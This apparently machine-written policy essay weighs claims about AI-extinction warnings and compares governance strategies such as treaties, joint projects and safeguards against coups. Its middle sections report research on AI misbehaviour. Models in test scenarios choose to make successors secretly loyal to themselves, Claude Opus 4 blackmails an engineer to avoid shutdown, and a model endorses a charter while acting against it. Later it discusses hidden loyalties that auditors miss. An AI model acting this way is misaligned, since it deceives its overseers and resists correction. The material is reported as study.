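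The atomic bomb fits his prediction well. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build one, and the United States built one first. But "every" is too strong. President Nixon ended American work on offensive biological weapons in 1969, although the army had already worked on them for more than 25 years.

A warning can encourage a race because it can convince officials that AI is powerful as well as dangerous. In the earlier example of two rival governments, one with a 70 per cent chance of winning would hold back only if it put the risk of extinction above about 21 per cent. If hearing about superintelligence makes its officials value winning at 200 instead of 100, that threshold rises to about 59 per cent. A campaign that convinces them of AI's power but raises their estimate of the risk only from 10 per cent to 40 has made a race more likely.

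The warnings can still give officials a reason to race if they believe advanced AI would bring great power but trust their own engineers to handle the dangers. Officials who accepted Yudkowsky and Soares's whole thesis would have no reason to race, because winning would gain them nothing.

Landau-Taylor also argues that slowing AI down wouldn't help even if campaigners succeeded. He thinks the American government is becoming less competent, so a ten-year delay would leave the decision to worse people. He says supporters of a pause can't explain why a delay would lead to wiser choices, except for Yudkowsky's plan to wait for smarter humans. Otherwise, he says, delay makes sense mainly for people who want time to take power themselves.

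Safety research is an obvious answer, and he passes over it too quickly. If research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year and declining institutions raise it by 3 per cent, a ten-year delay still cuts the risk by about half. The delay would increase the risk only if declining institutions raised it by more than 11 per cent a year. He would probably doubt that alignment research progresses that steadily, and he might be right, but then the disagreement is about research as well as government.

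### What Washington did in late 2026

Events in the autumn of 2026 came close to testing the prediction. OpenAI's models had hacked into outside systems, and in September Altman, Dario Amodei and Musk called for slower AI development. On 29 September President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

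Under the accord, each company monitors its own models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor check those controls, and an independent board committee receives the results. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it creates no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled.

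Security officials took on larger roles over the following weeks. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that on 4 October Trump put his director of national intelligence in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which would consult AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, among others. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division. Its job is to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals, and to advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

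None of these steps set up a military project to build superintelligence, but that doesn't refute Landau-Taylor. He predicted what a government would do if it thought AI was too dangerous to leave to private companies, and Trump left it to them. The government seems to have accepted that AI will be powerful, but not that it is too dangerous for companies to build. Trump says that AI will eclipse the Industrial Revolution and has promised not to "stifle" it. Landau-Taylor warned about this kind of selective hearing, but the extinction warnings probably didn't cause it. Trump already wanted American dominance in AI as part of his legacy, and the companies had many reasons of their own to encourage him.

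Under the Justice Department's memorandum, the task force can ask the department's offices and federal prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an investigation involving AI, and again before they bring charges or settle the case. The ordinary purpose is to stop two offices from pursuing the same case, but the notices also let a few senior officials learn early about any case against an AI company, including one the president favours or dislikes. People who worry about lock-in might pay more attention to this. It is far from an AI-enabled coup, but a leader who wanted one would find it useful to influence both the companies and the people who investigate them.

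The government also took over the campaigners' vocabulary. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. In *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) had to tell readers of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that the accord uses the term to refer broadly to AI. If the official definition is that broad, people in Washington will take a bill to ban superintelligence for a bill to ban all AI. Landau-Taylor had described a similar change to the phrase "AI safety", which campaigners coined and then gave up after other groups adopted it for smaller worries.

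The American response could still change. Hiscott and Hendrycks also describe the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities elected in November will investigate what AI companies have been doing. A few months of policy under one president with strong views can't show how governments in general respond to a warning.

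### The charge of distraction

In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Intercept columnist Lennard (2026) criticises the timing of the warnings. She asks why three billionaires would all warn about their own products in the same week. She thinks it hardly matters whether they are sincere, because talk of extinction is convenient for them either way. It came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. She raises the possibility that the warnings are hype to attract investors, but also mentions that AI stocks fell after them, which would make them ineffective as hype.

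AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates how automated systems affect people, makes the argument more systematically. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but objects to calculations that include so many future people that no violation of anyone's rights today can count for as much. The percentages come from asking experts for their opinions about something that has never happened, even though they look scientific.

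They also explain why companies might like the subject of extinction. If AI stays under control, the companies keep their profits, and if it kills everyone, profits won't matter. A company can therefore look responsible by funding extinction research at little cost, while a rule about discrimination or energy use might cost it money next year. This explains why an executive might sign a one-sentence statement about extinction. The explanation doesn't fit the demands of Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to stop the companies from building their main product.

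Loi and colleagues also argue that human rights abuses can weaken democracy, and that a weak democracy cooperates badly with other countries and may fail to deal with a catastrophe. They think this path is about as plausible as misaligned AI, but that researchers neglect it because it is harder to model. They admit that nobody has yet shown how common this bias is. If they are right, protecting people from police surveillance today also helps prevent permanent tyranny, and the choice between addressing present and future harms is partly false. Swoboda and colleagues similarly note that rules about current harms may also reduce existential risk.

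### Money, access and large firms

Critics with very different politics agree that the movement has bought influence. Landau-Taylor, who dislikes most regulation of AI, says that in 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation $10.5 million for AI governance work, to be spent at the discretion of RAND's president, Jason Matheny, a longtime effective altruist. Loi and colleagues, who want more regulation, say the same foundation directed $336 million to AI safety research. They add that one of its fellowships placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy.

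These sums are large for a political cause but small beside the industry's own money. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking $30 billion or more from investors in September 2026, and the $336 million is about 1 per cent of that. Having a fellow in a senator's office is evidence of access, but not evidence that the senator backed a law they would otherwise have opposed. If the movement had as much power in Washington as its critics fear, the accord would presumably have gone beyond self-policing.

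The accord partly supports the worry about large firms. The companies that signed it are to meet regularly to agree on standards, which later laws might copy. Big companies usually find such rules easier to follow. If auditors, monitoring and a board committee cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up with $40 million. For now nobody has to comply, so the standards don't yet put small rivals at a disadvantage.

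It is less clear that warnings of extinction gave these firms their role in policy discussions. Swoboda and colleagues think technology executives are prominent mainly because they already have power and money. They agree that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from current harms, which fairly describes what happened at the White House. But the executives could have made the same offer after a scandal about privacy or fraud.

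### What alarming headlines do to opinion

The best evidence on distraction comes from three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about either AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

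Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, and how much impact they would have. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses.

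| What people rated | When | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
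| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but they didn't consistently make people less worried about immediate harms. Only the May result for impact suggests that the headlines distracted people from those harms. It narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, and in the larger June study the effect was slightly positive. People in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. If anything, the February result suggests that a frightening story about AI makes people suspicious of AI in general.

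The experiments can't show what years of coverage would do, because participants read a handful of headlines once and answered straight away. These questions also let participants rate every danger highly, whereas a legislature has to choose which ones to work on. A committee that spends the spring on superintelligence can't spend those weeks on facial recognition, even if every member worries about both.

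*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as though it were human, likewise counts the experiments as evidence that the warnings don't distract individuals, but leaves open whether they divert funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Researchers could test this by comparing how many hearings, staff and enforcement cases governments devoted to discrimination or fraud by AI before and after extinction became a popular subject. They would still have to separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT, which became famous only about six months before the 2023 statement.

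Both sides can find examples in the politics of 2026. Bernie Sanders raised extinction, jobs and privacy in the same speech. The accord focuses on dangers such as hacking and biological and chemical threats, and by Business Standard's account does not cover the data centres and classrooms that Lennard cares about. But a president who promised not to stifle AI would probably have left those out anyway.

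### Stories that teach AI to misbehave

Language models learn from text that includes novels about murderous robots and essays about why AI might deceive its makers. A model that is told to act as an AI assistant might therefore imitate the AI described in that text. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. If it happens, everyone who publishes a detailed story about an AI takeover contributes slightly to the problem.

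Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They trained several versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one version on ordinary web text and another on web text with most of the material about AI removed. For two more, they added about 1 per cent of artificial documents to the ordinary text. These documents showed AI systems facing serious decisions and behaving badly in one version's training text and well in the other's.

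They then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, which they based on a passage from *AI 2027*, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios but not those in the other 1,503, so the researchers could check whether a model had learned something general.

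| What the model read | Bad choices on questions the documents covered | Bad choices on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the best evidence for the complaint, since the model chose badly less often when it was trained on little text about AI. But the filter removed science fiction and general discussion of AI along with any warnings, so this result doesn't show how much the warnings contributed. Adding more bad examples had a small effect on the covered questions and none on the others, while adding good examples had a very large effect on both.

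These figures are for models straight after they had read the text. Companies train models further before releasing them, so Tice and colleagues gave all four the same further training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. When they also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one with good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Even the model with extra bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. Perhaps a model that has learned to recognise bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. The result depended on timing, because some versions that read the bad examples only near the end of their early training stayed worse after the later training too.

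The documents also differed from most campaigners' warnings in that they described an AI that faced a choice and took the bad option, whereas most warnings argue that such an AI would be dangerous. Critch and Tsimerman's stories and *AI 2027*, which describe scheming machines in detail, are closer to the documents than the 2023 statement, which describes no behaviour.

### Whether this happens in deployed models

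Anthropic has given a similar explanation for the behaviour of its model Claude Opus 4, which blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down in fictional test scenarios, in up to 96 per cent of trials. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that the company's researchers thought science fiction was the most likely source.

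The published evidence doesn't quite establish that. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that, in an experiment with a smaller model, the kind of safety training the company used at the time hardly reduced the bad behaviour. This suggests that the behaviour came from the earlier stage of training on huge amounts of text, but it doesn't identify which text. To do that, the company would have to train a model of similar size without the stories and compare the two, as Tice and colleagues did with a much smaller model.

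Anthropic cut one model's rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent by training it on documents about the principles it should follow, together with stories about admirable AI. The company says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in this test, but that its methods can't yet rule out catastrophic behaviour in other situations.

Later training can undo good influences as easily as bad ones. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) tested models with up to 110 billion parameters on the invented job of a dispatcher who chooses ships for trading voyages. The researchers gave one model 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow an ethical charter, then trained it on 8,192 examples that fitted both the charter and pure profit-seeking. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When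 the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13 per cent, though the model still talked about the charter and endorsed it about as much as before.

Baines and colleagues didn't test warnings about AI, but their results suggest that what a model reads early on may matter less than what its developers teach it later. That weakens the case for asking campaigners to keep quiet. Even if they did, the novels and films would remain. Developers can add good examples to the training data with only a modest loss of general ability. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding them lowered average scores on tests of that ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

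If 1 per cent of a model's training text can improve its behaviour so much, a developer could use the same method to make it loyal to the wrong people, as Tice and colleagues acknowledge. And if a model can state its principles while acting against them, an inspector who only talked to it might not notice. The risk of hidden loyalties depends much more on the developers' choice of training text than on anything campaigners publish.

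### Which claims have the best evidence

From strongest to weakest, the evidence supports the four claims in this order:

1. **The warnings helped to start the laboratories.** There is a record of money and personal links, and Altman has said that Yudkowsky's influence was critical. The size of the effect on the speed of AI is unknown.
2. **Writing about AI teaches models to misbehave.** Controlled experiments support an effect in small models, but they don't separate warnings from fiction, and developers seem able to reverse it.
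3. **The warnings push governments to race.** American policy in late 2026 fits part of the prediction, but the government had its own reasons for promoting AI and didn't take over its development.
4. **The warnings distract from present harms.** The best experiments found no consistent effect on public concern, and nobody has properly tested the effect on legislation.

Ranking the claims by how much harm each effect could do would change their order. A company that started a few years early, or a model that learned bad habits from a story, leaves people time to respond. A government that built a superintelligence in secret, because campaigners had convinced it of how much it could gain, might not leave them that time. The third claim therefore deserves more attention than its evidence alone would justify.

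## Strategies that guard against both extinction and lock-in

A government that fears both extinction and permanent tyranny needs a policy that protects reasonably well against both. People have proposed several such policies, and a government could combine some of them.

### Four scenarios from MIRI

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compared four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. Both work at MIRI and later helped write its draft agreement. (Peter Barnett is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.) They assessed each response for four dangers: losing control to AI, which they think would probably mean extinction; misuse, for example by terrorists; war between great powers; and the lock-in of harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

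In Barnett and Scher's preferred scenario, governments first build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring needed to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere. Governments could build it before agreeing to use it. Later they might halt frontier AI development, at first for months or years and then for as long as researchers needed to make it safe, which could be decades or centuries. Barnett and Scher admit that this strategy is incomplete because it leaves open how people would develop AI after the halt.

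In the US National Project, the American government takes charge of the country's AI development and races to build a superintelligence, hoping to use it to control AI everywhere else. Barnett and Scher list seven ways this could fail. For example, China might pull ahead, the AI might be misaligned, someone might use it to seize power, or the project's leaders might worry so much about abusing it that they never use it. Barnett and Scher call the strategy extremely dangerous and discuss it mainly because they think the government may well adopt it.

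Barnett and Scher's third scenario, Light-Touch, is roughly the present situation, and the White House accord of September 2026 fits it well. Companies decide what to build, and the government does little more than help them with security. Some people like this arrangement because they expect it to spread power among several companies. Barnett and Scher aren't sure it would, since AI could still produce enormous inequality, and a company with rivals could still use extortion to gain power. They also doubt the arrangement can last, because they expect governments to step in once companies have AI that can design new weapons.

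In the Threat of Sabotage scenario, the United States and China keep AI weak by threatening to disrupt each other's most advanced projects with cyberattacks or, at worst, to destroy the data centres. Each country has to see what the other is building and be able to stop it in time. AI companies' security would therefore have to keep out terrorists but not foreign spies. Barnett and Scher are unsure how stable this would be. Even if it prevented an arms race, both countries might still rush to build more advanced AI for economic reasons and end up with a misaligned one.

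| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The last column gives some support to critics of a ban. No scenario has a low risk of lock-in, and a halt does no better than Light-Touch, so Barnett and Scher's case for a halt depends on the other three columns. They warn that central control of computing power creates a major risk of authoritarian control, and they list how to avoid it among their roughly 400 open research questions. But they think a halt agreed on by many countries would be safer than one imposed by a victorious superpower.

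These ratings are the authors' own judgements and have no probabilities attached. "Medium" could also cover very different kinds of lock-in, from a permanent ban to a company that nobody can remove from power.

### Restraint that is narrow and can end

A ban is less likely to become permanent if it covers few activities, expires unless governments renew it, and lets inspectors learn only what they need to know. MacAskill and Assadi suggest reauthorisation clauses for major treaties. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) sets out in detail how an AI treaty might end.

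Finke imagines that China and the members of NATO agree to limit the computing power that anyone can use to train an AI. The treaty lasts five years, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for raising the limit. The conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the governments can't agree on conditions by the deadline, they can extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

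A government can also leave early with four months' notice if something extraordinary happens. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, so members would have time to stay ahead of an outsider that had started to build one. MIRI's draft agreement is much harder to leave, since it has no end date and requires 12 months' notice.

Choosing the conditions for ending a ban is difficult. A fixed date is easy to check but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the last year buying chips for the day the treaty ended. If governments waited for several years without an AI accident, someone who wanted to keep the ban could cause one. An AI system might also pass a safety test without being safe. In an example Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from an AI system, and none succeeded on all ten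 test cases. When anyone could try, several people did so within five days.

Past treaties offer little guidance, because none of those in Finke's survey was set to end once countries reached a stated goal. They deal mainly with countries that want to leave early, which can happen at bad moments. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of navies. By 1937 it was free of those limits and at war with China. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension and expired in 2026, after Russia had suspended its participation.

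Whether a treaty lasts depends heavily on what happens if governments disagree about continuing it. Suppose two governments review a treaty every five years, and each has an 80 per cent chance of wanting to continue it, independently of the other and of earlier reviews.

| Rule at each review | Chance of surviving one review | Chance of lasting 20 years | Chance of lasting 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
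| The treaty ends unless both governments renew it | 64% | 26% | 2% |
| The treaty continues unless both governments end it | 96% | 88% | 69% |

Governments support the treaty equally in both rows, but it will probably lapse within 20 years under the first rule and probably outlive most of its negotiators under the second. As a compromise, one treaty could use both rules. The limit on training could continue by default, because a sudden lapse would be dangerous. Powers to question researchers or search buildings could expire by default, because a future dictator would most want to keep those.

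Inspectors might also be able to check compliance while learning very little else. In nuclear disarmament, an inspector needs to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design. Physicists have proposed sending neutrons through the object towards a row of detectors. Beforehand, the owner secretly loads the detectors with the reverse of the pattern a real warhead would produce, so a real warhead brings every detector to the same total, while a fake leaves the totals uneven. The inspector randomly chooses which set of loaded detectors to use with each object, so the owner can't match a special set to a fake.

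In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026), a physicist at the Astera Institute, mentions this kind of inspection as a promising model, along with software that checks DNA orders without decrypting them. The equivalent for AI would be a chip that could prove it had taken no part in a large training run without revealing what it had done instead. Scher and colleagues want countries to develop secure on-chip controls like this, but expect inspectors to need regular physical access at first. Nielsen doesn't think anyone yet knows how to build surveillance that keeps people safe without requiring them to trust whoever runs it.

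### A joint project of several democracies

Several democracies could also build advanced AI together. They would pool their chips and researchers, and any large training run or release would need the approval of several governments. The members would no longer have to race each other, and one country's leader would find it harder to take control. If no outsider were close behind, the project might also manage the short pause before deployment that Bostrom recommends.

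In 2024 Dario Amodei argued that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear lead in AI and then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they cooperated. But China might see such a project as an attempt to dominate it, and coalition members would have a reason to cut corners on safety if they feared a Chinese project. Barnett and Scher say the US National Project carries a high risk of loss of control, war and lock-in. Adding allies might reduce the risk of lock-in, but it would do little to prevent loss of control or war if the project were still racing China.

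Including China would remove the main rival. Barnett and Scher suggest that countries might eventually run a single cautious project like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Finke argues that a global project of this kind would need cooperation that may be unprecedented and, if it succeeded, could become more powerful than some of its members. If the treaty required a particular country to join before the ban could be lifted for everyone else, that country could keep the ban in place by refusing.

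CERN is a reassuring example partly because its work is harmless. Its founding convention rules out military research and requires it to publish its results, so a country that took over the laboratory would gain little. A superintelligence project would have to keep its most important results secret, and its computers would be extremely valuable to any country that seized them.

Voting rules protect the members only if nobody can ignore the rules. If all the chips were in Texas, an American president could send soldiers to the data centre, however many votes Canada and Japan had. The members could guard against this by dividing the hardware among several countries, or by using chips that stop working unless several governments keep approving their use. Either method would slow the project and give spies more places to break into.

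### Defensive technology and resilience

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants people to speed up protective technologies, such as vaccines and secure software, instead of slowing technology in general. In 2023 he named this approach d/acc, where the *d* stands for defensive, decentralised and democratic, among other words. It should reduce the harm that terrorists or rogue AI systems could do without giving anyone authority over everyone else's research.

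In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) gives a reason to prefer defence to alignment. He thinks people worry too much about whether a superintelligence will obey and too little about the power it will give to whoever uses it. A system with enough knowledge of biology to cure diseases would also have the knowledge to create them. An obedient one could therefore be catastrophic in the hands of a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that released sarin gas in the 1990s.

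Developers try to prevent such misuse by limiting what their systems will do, but these limits are often easy to remove. Evo 2's developers trained the AI model on DNA from about 128,000 genomes, but left out every virus that infects animals, plants or other complex organisms. The model was very bad at designing human viruses, but its developers published it, so anyone could train it further on those viruses.

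Nielsen compares limits like these to trying to make matches safe. Societies deal with fire mostly by changing the match's surroundings. They use slow-burning materials, install smoke alarms, inspect buildings and pay for fire brigades. As of 2014, Americans spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. A similar effort against engineered diseases might make it much harder for a virus to spread through buildings. Nielsen repeats the half-serious observation that high-security laboratory space costs only a few times as much as ordinary property in San Francisco.

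Nielsen doesn't expect companies to pay for most of this. Airlines invest in safety because everyone notices a crash, and deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50 in 50 years. Companies have much less reason to prevent harms that appear slowly or fall on strangers, as asbestos makers showed. Nielsen wants people who work on AI safety to ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or builds up the rest of society. He thinks much alignment research does harm by that test, because it makes AI more attractive to customers and so speeds up its development.

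Barnett and Scher doubt that defence can be enough. It would have to work against every weapon that could cause a catastrophe, and threats of retaliation don't deter terrorists who are willing to die. Suppose there are ten such weapons, and defenders have a 95 per cent chance of finding adequate protection against each. If those chances are independent, the defenders have only about a 60 per cent chance of protecting against all ten.

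In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen considers the possibility of cheap, simple weapons that no defence could stop, in which case people could protect themselves only by not developing the underlying science. He also admits that he sees no complete path to success. Many good defences depend on surveillance, which gives power to those who conduct it.

Defences can also help keep a dictator in power. A perfect missile shield would prevent anyone from removing him by force, whereas a vaccine would give him little special advantage. Someone who worries about lock-in should therefore favour defences that protect individuals and small communities over those that make governments invulnerable.

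### Safeguards against a seizure of power

A country could also make coups harder directly. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help anyone take power illegally and check it for hidden loyalties. They also recommend that no small group have sole access to the most capable systems. For example, if the president's office had a powerful AI to plan strategy, the legislature and the courts could have an equally capable one to scrutinise the office's actions.

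An auditor who only questioned a system might learn very little about whom it served. The model in the ship-dispatcher experiment, for example, still endorsed its ethical charter after a small change to its training data had made it put profit first. To find the cause, an auditor would need the full training data and a way to confirm that the system in use was the one she had examined. Under the White House accord, outside auditors are to check controls on hacking and other dangerous abilities, so they could easily miss a model that secretly served the company's chief executive.

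Using several auditors should help. If each has a 70 per cent chance of finding a hidden loyalty, and three work independently, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one will find it. If all three use the same method, they will probably miss the same things, and the chance stays close to 70 per cent.

These safeguards protect much more against tyranny than against extinction, although an audit of the training data might also uncover signs of misalignment. They can also make some risks worse. Giving more people access to powerful AI makes it more likely that one of them will misuse it or let someone steal it. A system that refuses illegal orders might mistake a legal order to shut down in an emergency for an illegal one and refuse it.

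### Viatopia

The other strategies mainly prevent disasters, but MacAskill thinks people also need a positive aim. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he proposes aiming for viatopia, a stage from which society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even though nobody yet knows what that future is. He compares this to getting a good education before choosing a career, or climbing to higher ground when lost in the wilderness.

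MacAskill contrasts this aim with two others. Utopians decide what the ideal society would be and try to build it, but past utopias mostly look terrible to later generations. "Protopians", a term he takes from the futurist Kevin Kelly, solve the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks they would struggle if AI caused many huge problems at once, because they would have no way to decide which to solve first.

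His list of conditions for viatopia begins with things that would help a society whatever it wanted to achieve:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technology
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

He adds conditions that would help people to choose well:

- many possible futures remain open
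- people are able and willing to reflect on their values
- better arguments win out over time
- decisions help people to get what they value
- nobody can easily overturn these arrangements

One objection is that this is too vague to guide anyone. MacAskill criticises protopians for being unable to say whether governments should speed up AI or slow it down, but his own list doesn't settle that either. It includes both abundance, which is a reason to speed up, and low catastrophic risk, which is a reason to slow down. He calls the list provisional and doesn't say how much weight each item should get.

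The list is more useful for comparing policies that are equally good at preventing extinction. A treaty that expires after twenty years clearly does better on it than one with an inspectorate that nobody can dissolve. The list also counts against letting whoever reaches other star systems first keep them for good. Viatopia therefore works better as a checklist for improving a plan than as a way of choosing between very different ones. One danger is that a group claiming to know which arguments are better could use it as an excuse to run everyone else's debates.

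| Strategy | How it works | Danger it reduces most | Danger it may increase | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, reversible restraint | Governments limit AI training for a fixed term and inspect as little as they can | Extinction, and a ban that never ends | A sudden race when the limit lapses | Finke; MacAskill and Assadi for renewal clauses |
| Joint project of democracies | Several governments build AI together and must approve major steps | Racing among allies, and control by one leader | War or a faster race with countries left out | Amodei, in a similar form |
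| Defence and resilience | People develop protections faster than weapons | Misuse and attacks by rogue AI | Surveillance, and regimes that nobody can defeat | Buterin and Nielsen |
| Safeguards against coups | Auditors look for secret loyalties, and several institutions have access to powerful AI | Permanent rule by a small group | Misuse and theft | Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar |
| Viatopia | People aim for conditions that let them choose a good future later | Lock-in of a mediocre or bad future | Delay, or rule by those who claim to know best | MacAskill |

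### A comparison with numbers

Suppose a government has three options. It can let companies race under light rules, join a ban that expires unless members renew it, or join a ban with no end date. All the figures below are illustrative. The chance of lock-in applies only if people survive, and the loss is the share of the future's value that lock-in would destroy. With extinction worth 0 and a future free of lock-in worth 100, each option's expected value is

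100 × (1 − extinction risk) × (1 − chance of lock-in × loss)

| Strategy | Extinction risk | Chance of lock-in | Loss if lock-in occurs | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race under light rules | 20% | 10% | 50% | 76.0 |
| Renewable ban | 10% | 15% | 50% | 83.3 |
| Indefinite ban | 5% | 30% | 50% | 80.8 |

The renewable ban ranks first even though it isn't the best at preventing either danger. The next table varies one estimate at a time to show when the best choice changes. In the first row, the renewable ban always halves the race's extinction risk and the indefinite ban always cuts it to a quarter. In the second row, the loss is the same for all three strategies.

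| Estimate that changes | Race is best | Renewable ban is best | Indefinite ban is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk in a race | Below 5% | 5% to 30% | Above 30% |
| Loss if lock-in occurs | Above 182% | 33% to 182% | Below 33% |
| Chance of lock-in under the renewable ban | Never | Below 21% | Above 21% |
| Extinction risk under the renewable ban | Never | Below 13% | Above 13% |

Someone who thinks a dictatorship would destroy half of the future's value and someone who thinks it would destroy nine tenths should both choose the renewable ban. The race ranks first only if the loss exceeds 182 per cent, which would make a future under dictatorship almost as bad as a free one would be good.

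The extinction risk matters much more. On these assumptions, someone who puts it at 2.6 per cent should prefer the race, and Yudkowsky and Soares should prefer the indefinite ban. Scott Alexander's range of 20 to about 33 per cent includes the 30 per cent threshold, so the policy he should prefer depends on where in that range he puts the risk.

The table's ranking depends on its assumption, shared by many critics of a ban, that a race would lead to less lock-in than a ban. If the race instead had a 15 per cent chance of lock-in, the same as the renewable ban, it could never come first, however small the extinction risk. Lock-in could also be worse after a race because the rulers would have a superintelligence. If it meant a loss of 90 per cent after a race and 50 per cent under the other strategies, the renewable ban would beat the race at every level of extinction risk.

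The renewable ban's advantage also depends on how likely it is to lapse too early. Suppose its extinction risk is 5 per cent if it lasts as long as the danger does and 20 per cent if it lapses first. The 10 per cent in the table then implies a one in three chance of an early lapse. If that chance is above about 51 per cent, the indefinite ban becomes the better choice.

Under the earlier rule that both governments must renew every five years, a ban that needed to last 20 years would have a 74 per cent chance of lapsing too early. To bring that chance below 51 per cent, each government would have to be at least 89 per cent likely to favour renewal at each review. A simple expiry date may therefore be worse than none if governments easily lose interest. Automatic short extensions would help, as would raising the limit gradually, which Finke favours.

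### Whether dispersed power can stop a reckless actor

Many of these proposals spread power among more people, which could make it harder to stop someone reckless. If ten companies could each build a superintelligence, and each had a 2 per cent chance a year of launching one carelessly, the chance that at least one did so would be about 18 per cent a year. A single authority could forbid such launches, but it might become the dictatorship these proposals are meant to prevent.

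One strategy is to limit who can build AI but give many parties the power to stop it. Finke mentions proposals for countries to hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them can halt development by withholding a key. How many key holders should have to agree to a shutdown? Suppose there are five, and each is 90 per cent likely to support a necessary shutdown in an emergency and has a 5 per cent chance, over a decade, of wanting to use the power for selfish ends.

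| Key holders needed for a shutdown | Chance of stopping a dangerous project | Chance of abuse in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | Over 99.9% | 23% |
| Any three | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| All five | 59% | Below 0.0001% |

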